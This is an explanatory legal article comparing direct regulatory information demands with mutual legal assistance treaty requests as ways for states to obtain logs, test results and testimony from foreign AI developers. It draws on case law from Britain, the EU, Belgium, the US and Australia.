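# How states obtain information from AI developers abroad: direct regulatory demands and mutual legal assistance treaties

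## What are the two ways to obtain information from a company abroad?

Governments that supervise artificial intelligence often need information held by a company in another country. A state can send the company a direct demand, which is a written demand for information under the state's own law. Or it can ask the government of the company's home country to collect the material, usually by sending a treaty request under a mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT). Under an MLAT, one state collects evidence on its territory for another state's criminal case.

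Both channels are much older than AI. Competition authorities have long requested information from foreign companies, and police have long used treaties to obtain bank records and emails. Frontier AI developers, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, have been among the recipients of information requests since 2026, when the European Union sent its first ones under its AI Act.

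Suppose a developer in country B sells an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software for a customer. The developer has customers in country A but no office there. The agent corrupts the order records of several firms in A, and the firms lose money. The AI regulator in A wants the agent's logs, the results of the developer's pre-release tests, and an explanation from the staff who built the agent and dealt with the incident. All of this is in B, or at least controlled by people there.

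### What authorities want, and why it is abroad

A regulator could ask for more than that. Some of what frontier developers hold travels easily, and some hardly at all:

- Technical documentation records how the developer built the model, with what data and computing power, and for what uses. Most developers write much of it for their own purposes, so sending it costs little.
- Risk assessments contain the results of tests for dangerous abilities and the reasoning behind a decision to release.
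- Incident logs are time-stamped records of what the agent received, what it did and which tools it used. Companies often delete logs on a schedule, so a slow request may arrive too late.
- Access to the model lets an authority's own testers try it, usually over the internet. Access to the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, is a far bigger thing to ask, since whoever has a copy of them can run the model.
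- Interviews require a person in B to talk, willingly or under compulsion.
- Users' conversations with the model concern people who may have nothing to do with the incident, and the developer's home law may forbid it to hand them over.

For most states, nearly all of this information is held abroad. Only a few companies can pay for the computing power and specialist labour needed to train a frontier model, and most of them are American or Chinese. They also sell their services remotely, so a customer in state A gets a result while the records that would explain it stay with the developer. Models with published weights are a partial exception. A's regulator can download and test one without asking anybody, and whoever runs the model has the logs, but the developer's internal test results are still in state B.

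*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) concluded that a British law on frontier AI had to cover foreign companies. The paper suggested applying the law to companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. But it warned the government against extending its power too far outside its jurisdiction. It preferred that the government rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible and act directly only in emergencies.

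It can be hard to say whether digital records are abroad. *Investigative Jurisdiction* (Shurson, 2025), a legal article on police access to data, gives the example of London detectives who want a suspect's emails from an American company. An Irish subsidiary manages the company's British accounts, the emails are on servers in Iceland with some copies in Britain, and the subscriber's details are in Ireland. Because of such cases, some states now look at who controls the data and where that company offers its services, rather than where the data is stored. Similarly, the agent's logs might be on a rented server in A, but the regulator would still need somebody in B to unlock them.

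### Who sends what to whom

A direct demand usually takes the form of a request for information (RFI), a regulator's formal written demand for documents or answers by a deadline. In *Investigative Powers in Practice* (2018), the European Commission described its procedure for competition cases, and that procedure is a fair model for other regulators. Officials state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what they want, set a deadline (usually at least two weeks), and list the penalties. They can send a simple request, which the company may ignore, although any answer it gives must not be misleading. They can also issue a formal decision, which obliges the company to answer and which the Commission can enforce with fines and with periodic penalty payments that add up until the company complies.

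The regulator then has to deliver the document to the company. Lawyers call this service, and whether the document is binding may depend on it. The company replies directly to the regulator. The process does not require the government of B to take part or even know about it.

If the company refuses, A's regulator can fine it, but a developer without property in A can leave the fine unpaid. The European Commission admitted in 2018 that it sent requests to companies outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) but had so far refrained from enforcing procedural fines or periodic penalties against them. Instead, it frequently sent the request to a subsidiary inside the EU and required the subsidiary to answer for the whole group. A's regulator can't do this because the developer in B has no subsidiary in A.

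A treaty request takes a longer path. An investigator or prosecutor in A, the requesting state, describes the criminal case and the evidence needed. A's central authority, the office that handles treaty requests, sends this to its counterpart in B, the requested state. In the usual process, as Shurson describes it, B's central authority then reviews the request against B's own legal standards, and an independent judicial authority examines it and issues a binding order. In the United States, the central authority is the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs. US federal courts can issue search warrants, subpoenas and other orders for foreign investigators under the Foreign Evidence Request Efficiency Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2016).

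The developer receives an order from a court in its own country and gives the logs to B's authorities, who pass them to A. If the developer disobeys, B's courts can punish it, because its offices, bank accounts and managers are within their reach. This is the main strength of the treaty channel. The drawback is that officials in B have to agree, and everybody has to wait for them.

### The power to make rules and the power to enforce them

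A state can send a demand directly to a company abroad, but it may still need a treaty because its power to make rules extends further than its power to enforce them. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make rules that apply to given persons or conduct, sometimes abroad. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to compel obedience by official acts, and in principle it stops at the border. The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit borrowed a standard illustration in *Federal Trade Commission v. Compagnie De Saint-Gobain-Pont-a-Mousson* (1980), that of a citizen of one country who lives in another. His own country may make it an offence for him not to come home for military service, but it may not act against him on the other country's soil if he stays away.

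The classic authority is the Lotus case. On 2 August 1926 a French mail steamer, the Lotus, collided on the high seas with a Turkish collier, the Boz-Kourt, which sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, a French lieutenant, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France protested that Turkey had no right to try him, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

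France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that permitted the trial. The Court disagreed and found for Turkey in 1927. The judges split six to six, and the President's casting vote decided the case, as *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore* records.

The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power "in any form" on another country's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. When making rules and trying cases at home, however, a state has "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its laws and the jurisdiction of its courts to people and acts abroad, unless a specific rule forbids it. Turkey had complied with both rules. Its police had arrested Demons in a Turkish port, and the harm had occurred on a Turkish ship, which the Court treated like Turkish territory. Turkey would have needed French consent to send its police to arrest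 him in France.

Lawyers have since somewhat narrowed states' freedom to regulate things abroad. Shurson describes a requirement that a state have a "genuine connection" to whatever it regulates abroad. Harmful effects within the state can establish that connection.

Country A can meet that requirement. Because its firms suffered the damage, it may make a rule that developers whose agents work in A must keep logs and account for incidents. But A may not send inspectors to B to copy the servers. A treaty request easily stays within this limit, because B has consented to the procedure in advance and B's own officials compel the developer to provide the information.

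### A letter that threatens a fine

A direct demand is harder to classify because no official of state A enters state B, yet someone in B receives a letter or email saying that the company will have to pay a penalty if it does not hand over its logs.

Shurson sides with what she calls the dominant view, that an order to produce data is an act of executive power from the moment the state sends it, because it compels the recipient under threat of sanctions. She rejects the argument that A is still only applying a rule and enforces nothing until it tries to collect the fine, which it will do against property in A.

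The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, took a similar view in the Saint-Gobain case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, was investigating makers of fibreglass insulation. In September 1977 it sent a subpoena, an order to produce documents, by registered mail to the Paris headquarters of the French company Saint-Gobain. The company refused to comply, and the French embassy protested that the mailing infringed French sovereignty. A lower court ordered the company to comply, but the appeals court set that order aside.

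The court reasoned that a notice of the start of legal proceedings informs the recipient and lets him decide what to do next, whereas a subpoena orders him to act, and courts can punish disobedience at once. The judges therefore considered posting a notice abroad fairly harmless, but they considered posting a subpoena to be in itself an exercise of American power on French soil.

The decision is narrower than it sounds. The judges were interpreting an American statute that did not address the question, and Congress had amended it by the time they ruled. They also accepted that the FTC could have enforced the same subpoena after handing it to one of the company's officers or directors in the United States. Still, few judgments state the objection to demands sent by mail so clearly.

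The D.C. Circuit also objected to the timing of such orders. A state may regulate conduct abroad if that conduct has effects at home, but an investigator usually wants the documents in order to prove those effects. The state would then be ordering disclosure before anyone had established its right to regulate the conduct. According to The Legal 500's *EU Cartels* (2025), the President of the EU's General Court drew the opposite conclusion, confirming that the Commission must be able to request information from companies outside the EU so that it can assess whether their conduct is likely to have substantial effects inside it. That seems the better answer in the agent's case, because the firms in A can show their losses, but the logs may be the only evidence of whether the agent caused them.

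Governments object more to the threat of a penalty than to the request itself. Under Switzerland's *Federal Act on Private International Law*, a foreign court hearing a civil case may ask a party in Switzerland directly for evidence if the request carries no threat of penalty and arrives through legal assistance. The Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *Service of judicial documents in criminal matters* explains that in foreign criminal cases, Switzerland accepts most documents by post if the recipient is not the person being prosecuted, but does not accept a summons this way. China went further in 2026 and barred companies from complying with the European Commission's requests in one merger inquiry. *EU to press ahead with FSR information requests outside the bloc* (Ferrari, 2026) reported that the Commission still sent more requests.

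Shurson doubts that the strict rule still matches what states do. Belgian courts have required an American service provider to turn over data or pay a penalty. She proposes accepting such orders if the state has jurisdiction over both the crime and the provider, demands only digital evidence, and does not violate another state's sovereignty or illegally interfere with the rights of the people whose data it seeks. But she is writing about police, and a regulator with no crime to investigate would fail her first condition as worded.

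### Criminal, civil and administrative cases

That last point matters a great deal in practice, because the channels open to A depend on what sort of case it has.

Mutual legal assistance treaties (MLATs) exist for criminal cases, so a prosecutor in state A can use one if they suspect a crime, such as managers at the developer knowing of the fault and hiding it.

If the damaged firms sue the developer for compensation, the case is civil and a different treaty, the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970, applies, provided both countries have joined it. Under the Convention, a court can send a letter of request through a central authority to a court in the other country, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Some governments insist on this route. In the Fifth Circuit case *In Re Anschuetz & Co., Gmbh* (1985), Germany told an American court that taking testimony and producing documents in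 Kiel without a letter of request would violate German sovereignty.

The regulator in the invented case is instead checking whether a company has followed the rules, and the likely worst outcome is an administrative fine. States have only limited arrangements for helping each other with this kind of supervision. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the European Convention on the Obtaining Abroad of Information* (1978) acknowledges that mutual assistance was less developed in administrative matters than in civil, commercial or criminal ones, and rested mainly on informal or ad hoc arrangements. The convention was meant to fill that gap. Each member names a central authority, which must act on requests for facts and documents unless it has a ground for refusal, such as harm to the country's sovereignty or security. The convention has been in force since 1983, according to the Council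 of Europe, but the United States is not a party.

Some criminal treaties also cover certain regulatory investigations. The 2003 agreement between the United States and the EU, reproduced with a commentary in the U.S. Senate's *Mutual Legal Assistance Agreement with the European Union* (2006), extends assistance to certain administrative authorities if they are investigating with a view to a criminal prosecution or a referral to prosecutors. A regulator that expects to end with a fine and a compliance order cannot honestly meet this condition, so it has to make a direct demand to the company.

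## When may a regulator send a binding notice to a company with no local office?

A's regulator can write to anyone, but it can compel an answer only under a statute that applies to the recipient. Legislators often give an authority power over "any person" without making clear whether they mean anyone in the country or anyone in the world. Courts then have to decide what the legislators intended, which is a question of A's domestic law. Whether international law allows A to threaten a company in B is a separate question, which judges mostly consider indirectly, as a reason to read a statute narrowly.

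### What connects a foreign company to the regulator's country

States justify binding notices to foreign companies by pointing to a local branch or office, services offered to local users, effects within their territory, or a person's control over documents held elsewhere. Britain included most of these grounds in one section of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, which gave the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) new powers over large digital companies. A digital activity counts as linked to the United Kingdom if it has a significant number of British users, if the company carries on business there in relation to the activity, or if the activity is likely to have an "immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect" on British trade.

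A local branch is the safest link for a regulator, which can serve the notice there and usually has something to seize. Users are a weaker link, because a company that sells over the internet can acquire them in countries it never considered. Effects can be weaker still, though courts have accepted them for a long time. In Wood Pulp (1988), the European Court of Justice considered producers, most of them in Canada, the United States, Sweden and Finland, who had fixed prices for their European customers. It held that the deciding factor was where the producers carried out the agreement, whether or not they used local branches or agents to do so.

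Control, by contrast, lets a regulator obtain documents abroad through a company it can already reach. If a company in country A can obtain records from a server in country B, A's regulator can order the company to retrieve them without dealing with anybody in B.

In the invented case, A can point to both business and effects. But a connection that allows a state to regulate a company doesn't automatically allow an official to send it a binding notice. The British Act separately lists the people abroad to whom the CMA may give such a notice. They include British nationals, anyone who carries on business in the United Kingdom, and anyone on whom the CMA is considering imposing certain penalties.

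### The presumption that statutes stop at the border

Where the legislature has not drawn up such a list, courts in Britain assume that an Act does not apply to foreigners abroad unless the legislature shows that it should. This is called the presumption against extraterritorial effect. Lord Rodger gave the reasons for it in an earlier case, which *CMA v Volkswagen AG & BMW AG* (Flaux, Coulson and Green, 2024) quotes at length. He said it would usually be "objectionable in terms of international comity and futile in practice" for Parliament to assert authority over another country's subjects outside the United Kingdom. Comity is the practice, short of a legal duty, by which courts weigh another state's interests before ordering something that conflicts with its law.

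To apply the presumption, a judge first looks for express words extending the Act abroad. The British offence of torture, for example, covers acts in the United Kingdom "or elsewhere". Without such words, the judge may still infer that Parliament meant the Act to apply abroad, but the threshold is fairly high. The judge considers the Act's purpose and history, whether it could work without applying abroad, whether anybody could enforce it there, and whether the penalty is criminal. The answer can differ between sections of the same Act. The presumption is weak, if it applies at all, against the state's own nationals.

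None of this limits what Parliament can do. It is a rule for reading unclear statutes, and a clear sentence displaces it.

### The American parent company

The British case that regulators most have to worry about involves the Serious Fraud Office (SFO). Under section 2(3) of the Criminal Justice Act 1987, the SFO can order people to produce documents, and disobeying is a crime. In 2017 it was investigating the British subsidiary of KBR, Inc, an American engineering company that had no office in Britain and had never done business there. The subsidiary answered a first notice with some documents but said that any others were with its parent in the United States. In July, officers of KBR, Inc came to London for a meeting at the SFO's request, and the SFO handed one of them, the executive vice president, a second notice for material that the parent held abroad.

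A lower court upheld the notice. It reasoned that section 2(3) must have some effect abroad, since a British company could otherwise put its documents on a foreign server and refuse to produce them. It concluded that the power extended to foreign companies with a "sufficient connection" to the UK. The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, according to its summary of *R (on the application of KBR, Inc) v Director* (2021).

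The Act contained no express words about foreign companies, so the SFO had to rely on the Act's purpose. It argued that serious fraud often crosses borders and that Parliament must have wanted it to be able to obtain evidence abroad. The judges found that Parliament had provided for this in a different way. Since 1987 it had passed a series of Acts letting British investigators take part in mutual legal assistance, with rules on how recipients may use the documents and when they must return them. The judges thought it unlikely that Parliament had also wanted the SFO to have a broad power to compel foreign companies to produce documents without going through that process, under threat of criminal punishment and without any of those safeguards.

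The court therefore counted the treaty route against the SFO, as evidence of what Parliament had meant. It did not hold that a treaty prevents a state from using other means, which is a harder question.

The court also rejected the "sufficient connection" test because Parliament had not enacted one, and adopting it would have meant rewriting the statute. The lower court had worried about documents kept on foreign servers, but both sides agreed that a British company would have had to produce documents it kept abroad. That agreement did not help decide whether an American company had to produce documents held in the United States.

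The meeting in London did not help the SFO either. The judges in the Saint-Gobain case would have accepted a subpoena handed over in the regulator's own country, but the SFO had no power to demand KBR's foreign documents, however it served the notice. Qureshi, O'Shea and colleagues (2021), in *Case Comment*, call the meeting a "rather theatrical device". They also point out that the ruling does not protect British companies that keep documents overseas, or foreign companies that do business in Britain. The SFO's case against KBR collapsed after the ruling, according to Astraea Group.

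### The German car makers

Less than three years later, the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in a case that looked much the same. In March 2022 the CMA opened an investigation into a suspected cartel among car manufacturers over the recycling of old vehicles. It sent notices to the British subsidiaries of BMW and Volkswagen under section 26 of the Competition Act 1998, which lets it require documents from "any person". The notices also covered the German parents, which had no branch or office in Britain.

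BMW's subsidiary produced what it had and said it could not get documents from Germany. The parent refused to respond further, saying that the CMA had no power over it and that answering voluntarily might break German and EU data protection law. The CMA fined the parent £30,000, plus £15,000 for each day it did not comply. BMW appealed against the penalty, and Volkswagen challenged its own notice in court. Both companies won at first. The judges, who heard the cases together, called the CMA's reading of the Act "aggressively extraterritorial" and limited section 26 to people with a territorial connection to the United Kingdom.

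The Court of Appeal started from the same presumption but found enough in the Act to rebut it. The ban on cartels plainly covers agreements that companies make abroad, provided they carry them out in the United Kingdom or intend to. American, Canadian and Japanese firms with no presence in Britain would therefore break the law by agreeing to fix prices there. The CMA's general power to investigate covers such agreements too. Because the CMA may demand documents "for the purposes of an investigation", the court held that this power must extend as far as the investigation does. The court would have expected some sign in the Act if Parliament had wanted a narrower power.

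The lower court had seen almost no force in this argument. It reasoned that an investigation comes before any finding of infringement, so a ban that applies abroad does not imply a power to gather evidence there. The D.C. Circuit had raised much the same objection. The Court of Appeal gave more weight to the practical result of denying the power, which it thought would let conspirators meet offshore, leave no documents in Britain and be more or less immune. The CMA's lawyer told the judges that the CMA "frequently" used the power abroad.

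The court distinguished the SFO's case on two grounds that apply well beyond competition law. First, Parliament had never created a system for obtaining foreign evidence in competition cases comparable to mutual legal assistance in criminal ones. The British, American, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand authorities had signed a memorandum in 2020 anticipating such help, but it was administrative, and its model agreement had led to nothing. Second, by the time of the notices, ignoring one carried a civil penalty, whereas KBR, Inc had faced a criminal sanction.

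The comity objection failed because under section 26 the CMA "may" send a notice abroad but doesn't have to, so it can hold back when a foreign government would have good reason to object. The CMA's lawyer conceded that a surprise inspection of premises in another country was "out of the question", and that the CMA might struggle to enforce penalties there.

The two judgments are not entirely consistent. The SFO also argued that its power would be much less useful if it did not apply abroad, but the Supreme Court was not persuaded. The best explanation is that the SFO had another way to get the material and the CMA did not. The Supreme Court gave the car makers permission to appeal, as Hausfeld's *Competition Year in Review 2024* records. Meanwhile, Parliament settled the question for future cases in the 2024 Act. As Travers Smith's *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* explains,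 the CMA can now send notices to people outside the United Kingdom if they are party to a merger, under investigation for a competition offence or connected to the United Kingdom, and can ask for documents held abroad. A similar two-line clause for consumer protection lets the enforcer give a notice to a person outside the United Kingdom and require information held abroad. If the Competition Act had contained such a clause from the start, BMW and Volkswagen would have had little to dispute.

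### A subsidiary nearby and the records far away

The CMA also won on its fallback argument. British competition law, like the EU law on which Parliament modelled it, imposes duties on an "undertaking", meaning the whole business, however many companies it comprises. The lower court had accepted that a British subsidiary must produce documents it controls, including those held abroad, but not documents its parent withholds from it. The Court of Appeal held that a notice to one company in the group bound the whole group. The subsidiary could not object that it had no legal right to its parent's files, because whether to comply was an internal matter for the business.

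This doctrine is useful to a regulator because the group's representatives in the country can be fined if its headquarters refuses to send information, so the regulator doesn't have to send a threat of penalties abroad. But the court accepted that a company that really did not know how far its group extended might have a reasonable excuse.

The European Commission is defending a similar position against Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. In April 2024, its officials visited the company's Dutch and Polish offices unannounced under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, an EU law against foreign government subsidies that distort competition in Europe. They asked for the mailboxes of several employees, all Chinese citizens. *Court Order Highlights the European Commission's Extensive Dawn Raid Powers* (Squire Patton Boggs, 2024) reports that the company refused access, saying the emails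 were on its parent's servers in China. The Commission told it to preserve the mailboxes and asked for them again.

The two subsidiaries sued in May 2024. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech*, they argued that the Commission cannot make European companies retrieve data from the server of a group company outside the EU, and that retrieving it would put the group in breach of Chinese law. They also asked the EU's courts to suspend the Commission's measures until judgment. The General Court and the Court of Justice both refused, China Daily (2026) reported.

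In its order, the General Court accepted that effects in the EU can justify requests to companies outside it, which helps the Commission. But a judge deciding whether to suspend a measure considers how strong the case looks and how urgent the matter is, and leaves the law to the final judgment. Junck, Simon and colleagues therefore go too far when they read the order as a ruling that European subsidiaries can lawfully be required to open mailboxes held by an overseas parent.

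The General Court heard the main case on 14 April 2026. Crofts (2026) reported in *Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands* that Nuctech's lawyers warned the judges against interfering with a company's freedom to arrange its computer systems, and that the Commission's lawyers replied that a business active in Europe had to follow European rules and not hinder their enforcement. A month later, with the case still pending, China's Ministry of Justice forbade anyone to help with the Commission's measures. If Nuctech wins, any group could put its records out of reach by choosing where to keep its servers, while a loss could mean that opening a small sales office in Europe exposes the files of the whole group. Frontier AI developers with European subsidiaries have an obvious interest in the result, but the developer in B, which has no subsidiary in A, does not.

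### Selling to local users from abroad

The closest precedents for a developer with no local office are Belgian. In 2007 a prosecutor in Dendermonde wrote directly to Yahoo in California, which had no office in Belgium, to ask who was behind some Yahoo email addresses used for fraud. Yahoo answered that he should go through the American government. Belgian prosecutors charged the company with refusing to cooperate. The case reached the Court of Cassation, Belgium's highest criminal court, three times, and in December 2015 the court upheld a fine of €44,000.

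The court held that Yahoo was present in Belgium for the purposes of the demand because it took an active part in the country's economic life. It used the address yahoo.be, wrote in local languages, showed advertisements based on users' location and ran a help service for them. By choosing to do this, Yahoo had submitted to Belgian law. The court added that the demand was limited in scope and that no Belgian official had to travel or act abroad to carry it out.

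Belgian courts extended this reasoning to Skype, a company based in Luxembourg. In 2012, an investigating judge wanted to listen to suspects' calls. Skype supplied account data but not the calls, arguing that it had no technical means of intercepting them and that Belgium should have asked Luxembourg for help. The courts fined it €30,000, and the Court of Cassation dismissed its appeal in 2019. They treated the technical obstacle as Skype's own doing, because a company that offers a service in Belgium has to organise itself so that it can obey Belgian law. Skype would have had to change how its product worked, a much heavier demand than the prosecutor's request that Yahoo look something up.

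Australian law is more lenient, requiring online services to comply only as far as they can. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, the eSafety Commissioner, the country's internet safety regulator, can issue notices requiring these services to report on how they protect users. The Act also expressly covers acts and omissions outside Australia. On 22 February 2023 the Commissioner sent such a notice to Twitter, Inc, with 31 questions about child sexual abuse material and a deadline of 29 March. Three weeks after the notice, Twitter, a Delaware company, merged into X Corp., a Nevada company, according to eSafety's *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice*. X Corp. reported on time but left some questions blank and answered others only in part.

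X Corp argued that Twitter, Inc had ceased to exist when the two companies merged, and that its duty to answer the notice had ended then too. Justice Wheelahan of the Federal Court rejected this in October 2024. He held that under Nevada law the surviving company had taken over all of Twitter's liabilities, "including the regulatory obligations" (quoted in The Nightly's *Elon Musk's X Corp loses court challenge*). X Corp lost an appeal in July 2025 and then admitted the breach. In May 2026 Wheelahan (2026), in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)*, approved an agreed penalty of A$650,000, close to the maximum of A$687,500. He wanted a sum that a company of that size would not treat as a cost of doing business, but this one seems too small for that.

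The penalty judgment is of interest to foreign developers because it does not discuss whether X Corp had an office in Australia or where it kept its records. The regulator had received the supplementary answers by 5 May 2023, about ten weeks after it first wrote and long before any court ruled on the matter. The next three years of litigation produced a penalty for lateness and a precedent about mergers.

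### Why the notices to KBR and BMW had different fates

The statute behind a notice can matter more than the company's local presence. KBR, Inc, BMW and Volkswagen were all foreign parent companies with British subsidiaries and no British office, but only the German companies had to comply, mainly because the statutes differed. The Competition Act forbids certain conduct abroad, and the power to demand documents helps enforce that prohibition. The SFO sought documents from KBR, Inc under an Act that, as the judges read it, left foreign evidence to cooperation between governments.

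A company's presence in the country matters when the statute leaves open whether the regulator may send a notice to a company abroad, or when the legal test is presence, as in Belgium. Even in Belgium, presence has come to mean taking part in the local market, which a company can do from anywhere.

Suppose the AI regulator in A has a statute that lets it obtain information from "any person" and makes refusal a crime. The developer will cite KBR, but its case is weaker than KBR, Inc's was, because it sells to customers in A and KBR, Inc never did business in Britain. A court would still want some sign that the legislature meant the power to extend to B, and the criminal penalty would make the court more reluctant to find one.

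Suppose that A's law imposes duties on anyone whose AI agents operate in A, wherever the company is, and lets the regulator demand documents to check compliance, with a civil fine for refusal. The argument that succeeded against BMW and Volkswagen applies almost exactly. It is even somewhat stronger here because the regulator can get little or no assistance through treaties. That is otherwise a weakness for A, but it means the developer can't easily claim that the legislature intended the regulator to use a treaty.

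Under the Belgian test, much would depend on how the developer sells the agent. A website in A's language, prices in A's currency and a local support line would probably meet it. If the firms in A found the agent online and paid in dollars, the developer could argue that it had not sought their business.

The surest solution is a statute that expressly allows the regulator to send notices to companies abroad. The regulator's own courts must apply that statute, but it does not bind the company's home state, whose government may still regard the notice as an intrusion.

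### Is the threat of a fine an act of power abroad?

The argument that it is can be broken into four premises and a conclusion:

1. A state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless that state consents or international law permits it.
2. A notice that threatens a penalty is an exercise of power, because the recipient is not free to ignore it.
3. The state exercises that power where the company is, since the company receives the notice there and has to collect and send the records from there.
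4. The company's home state has not consented to such notices, and no other rule permits them.
5. Therefore the state breaks international law by sending the notice, even if it never collects a penny.

The first premise comes from the Lotus judgment, and few people dispute it. The D.C. Circuit and Shurson both support the second. The fourth is usually true for regulators, although that might eventually change if they send such notices for a long time without drawing protest.

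Defenders of direct demands mainly dispute the third premise. They reply that A only sends a letter, and that it punishes any refusal within A, against property there. The Belgian court reasoned similarly when it pointed out that no official had to act in the United States. A comparison with ordinary legislation strengthens the reply. A law that fines developers for failing to keep incident logs also pressures people in B to do work there, yet almost everybody regards it as a permissible use of prescriptive jurisdiction. It is hard to see why A may lawfully fine developers for failing to keep logs but not for refusing to send them.

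A law is general, whereas a notice is an official's command to a particular company. That difference seems a rather weak basis for separating lawful regulation from a violation of sovereignty. Tax authorities also send individual commands abroad. In the Jimenez case, which Flaux and colleagues discuss, the Court of Appeal upheld a notice from the British tax authority requiring a taxpayer who lived outside the country to provide information about his tax position.

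A more serious problem with the reply is that it would justify too much. If only the location of the fine mattered, A could order the developer to dismiss its chief executive or demolish a data centre in B, and fine it in A if it refused. B would be right to call that an attempt to govern its territory. So the location of the penalty can't be the whole defence. The Belgian court seems to have recognised this, because it also relied on Yahoo's part in the Belgian economy and on how little the prosecutor had asked for. Those two limits make the reply much more convincing, but they also make it a matter of degree.

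Government practice has not settled the question. In 1997 guidance that Flaux and colleagues quote, the European Commission said it could send requests to companies outside the bloc but "cannot impose sanctions" if they failed to comply. In 2018 it said it had so far refrained from doing so, which leaves open whether it could. Neither the Commission nor the CMA claims that it may send inspectors, so the disagreement is only about written requests.

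For the agent's logs, the reply is the stronger argument. The logs record what the developer's product did to customers in A, the developer can copy them in an afternoon, and A's regulator has no other way to check the company's account. The pre-release tests are less closely connected to A, because the developer ran them in B before releasing a product that it sells in many countries, but they still bear directly on whether it knew about the fault. A's case would be weaker if it also asked for the agent's conversations with users in other countries, who have no connection to A and whose privacy B may protect by law.

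Demanding an explanation from staff is harder to justify. A can reasonably require the company to explain its documents in writing, as the CMA can under section 26. Ordering an engineer who lives in B to appear for questioning, with a personal fine for not appearing, would go much further. The engineer may have no connection to A except working for a company that chose to sell there.

When A's regulator tries to collect the fine, the developer's only property in A may be the fees that its customers there have not yet paid. To collect more than that, the regulator would have to ask B's courts to enforce a foreign penalty, which requires B's consent.

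## How does a mutual legal assistance request work, and what can it not obtain?

A treaty request gives A the help of B's courts, but A has to meet B's legal standards. Before mutual legal assistance treaties (MLATs), prosecutors relied on letters rogatory, in which a court in one country asks a court in another for help as a courtesy. The first American MLAT, with Switzerland, came into force in 1977. A U.S. Senate report on the 1994 treaty with Britain still described letters rogatory as the customary method where no treaty applies.

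Since so many frontier developers are American, suppose that B is the United States. The Office of the Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the Department of Justice (DOJ), gives an unusually frank account of how the United States handles foreign requests in its *Audit of the Criminal Division's Process for Incoming Mutual Legal Assistance Requests* (2021). Its auditors interviewed and surveyed the people who do this work.

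### From the prosecutor's desk to the developer and back

1. A prosecutor in A drafts the request. It has to describe the suspected crime, identify the accounts or records, and explain why they are likely to contain evidence. The prosecutor is writing for a foreign legal system, and many get it wrong. Some believe that an American government attorney can simply order a company to produce documents, when the attorney needs a court order.
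2. A's central authority sends the request to Washington. It can return a weak draft to the prosecutor, but an American official told the auditors that in many countries it just passes the request on without checking whether it is legally sufficient.
3. The Office of International Affairs gives the request a case number, and one of its lawyers compares it with the treaty and with US law. The lawyer should finish this within two to four weeks, and can then accept the request, ask for more facts or refuse. A Cyber team handles electronic evidence from communications service providers. The auditors defined these broadly enough to include companies that offer applications over a network, so the developer of an online agent would probably count as one.
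4. A US government attorney prepares an application to a court. Until 2009, this had to be a federal prosecutor in the district where the evidence was, who usually had more pressing cases at home. The Foreign Evidence Request Efficiency Act now lets the Office apply to a court in Washington itself. It still refers some requests to the federal prosecutors in Northern California, where many technology companies are. In 2021 that office had one attorney and one paralegal working full-time on them.
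5. A federal judge decides on the application under the U.S. Code's *18 USC 3512*, which is part of the same Act.
6. The developer receives the order and produces the material. For electronic evidence, an FBI agent swears to the facts in any application for a search warrant and then executes the warrant. In most cases the court also forbids the company to tell the user about it.
7. FBI contractors go through what the company sent and take out anything that the warrant doesn't describe. This can be slow if there is a lot of material or if it is in a foreign language.
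8. The Office sends the rest to A's central authority, which gives it to the prosecutor.

The developer has less say in this than it would have over a direct demand. It can ask the American judge to narrow or cancel the order, as it could in a domestic case. But the agreement between the United States and the European Union, like other American MLATs, gives private parties no right to block a request or suppress evidence. Their existing rights under domestic law stay the same, according to the State Department's analysis, which the U.S. Senate printed.

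Officials in B can delay a request for reasons unrelated to A's case. In 2021, four of the sixteen attorneys on the Cyber team could file even the simpler kind of court application on their own. All other filings, including every search warrant, went through one supervisor, and several attorneys complained to the auditors about the queue. In late 2017 the Office temporarily stopped sending cases to Northern California because the department had changed its policy on secrecy orders and nobody had yet agreed on a new procedure.

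### Crimes in both countries, and other grounds for refusal

Dual criminality is the condition that the conduct be a crime in both states. A US judge can approve a search warrant for a foreign case only if the conduct would be punishable in the United States by more than a year in prison, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §3512*, a summary of the statute. Other orders don't carry that condition, although a particular treaty may add one.

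The condition could become a problem for AI cases. Suppose A's parliament makes it a crime to release an agent without prescribed safety tests. If American law has no equivalent, no judge could issue a warrant for the developer's files. Fraud and deliberate damage to computers are crimes almost everywhere, so a prosecutor would do much better to rely on those charges if the facts support them.

B can also refuse a request to protect its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. The agreement with the European Union preserves these grounds in the older treaties and applies similar principles where there was no treaty. The grounds are very broad, and in practice B judges for itself whether they apply. A government that regards frontier AI as a strategic asset could easily use them to withhold a model's weights, and perhaps also the results of tests of whether the model can help with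 weapons. It would have more trouble arguing that the order records of a few foreign firms were a matter of national security.

The negotiators barred both sides from citing bank secrecy to refuse a search for a suspect's bank accounts, and from refusing evidence merely because the other side has a different system of data protection. They still allowed refusal in exceptional cases, where sending particular data would raise difficulties so fundamental that they affected essential interests.

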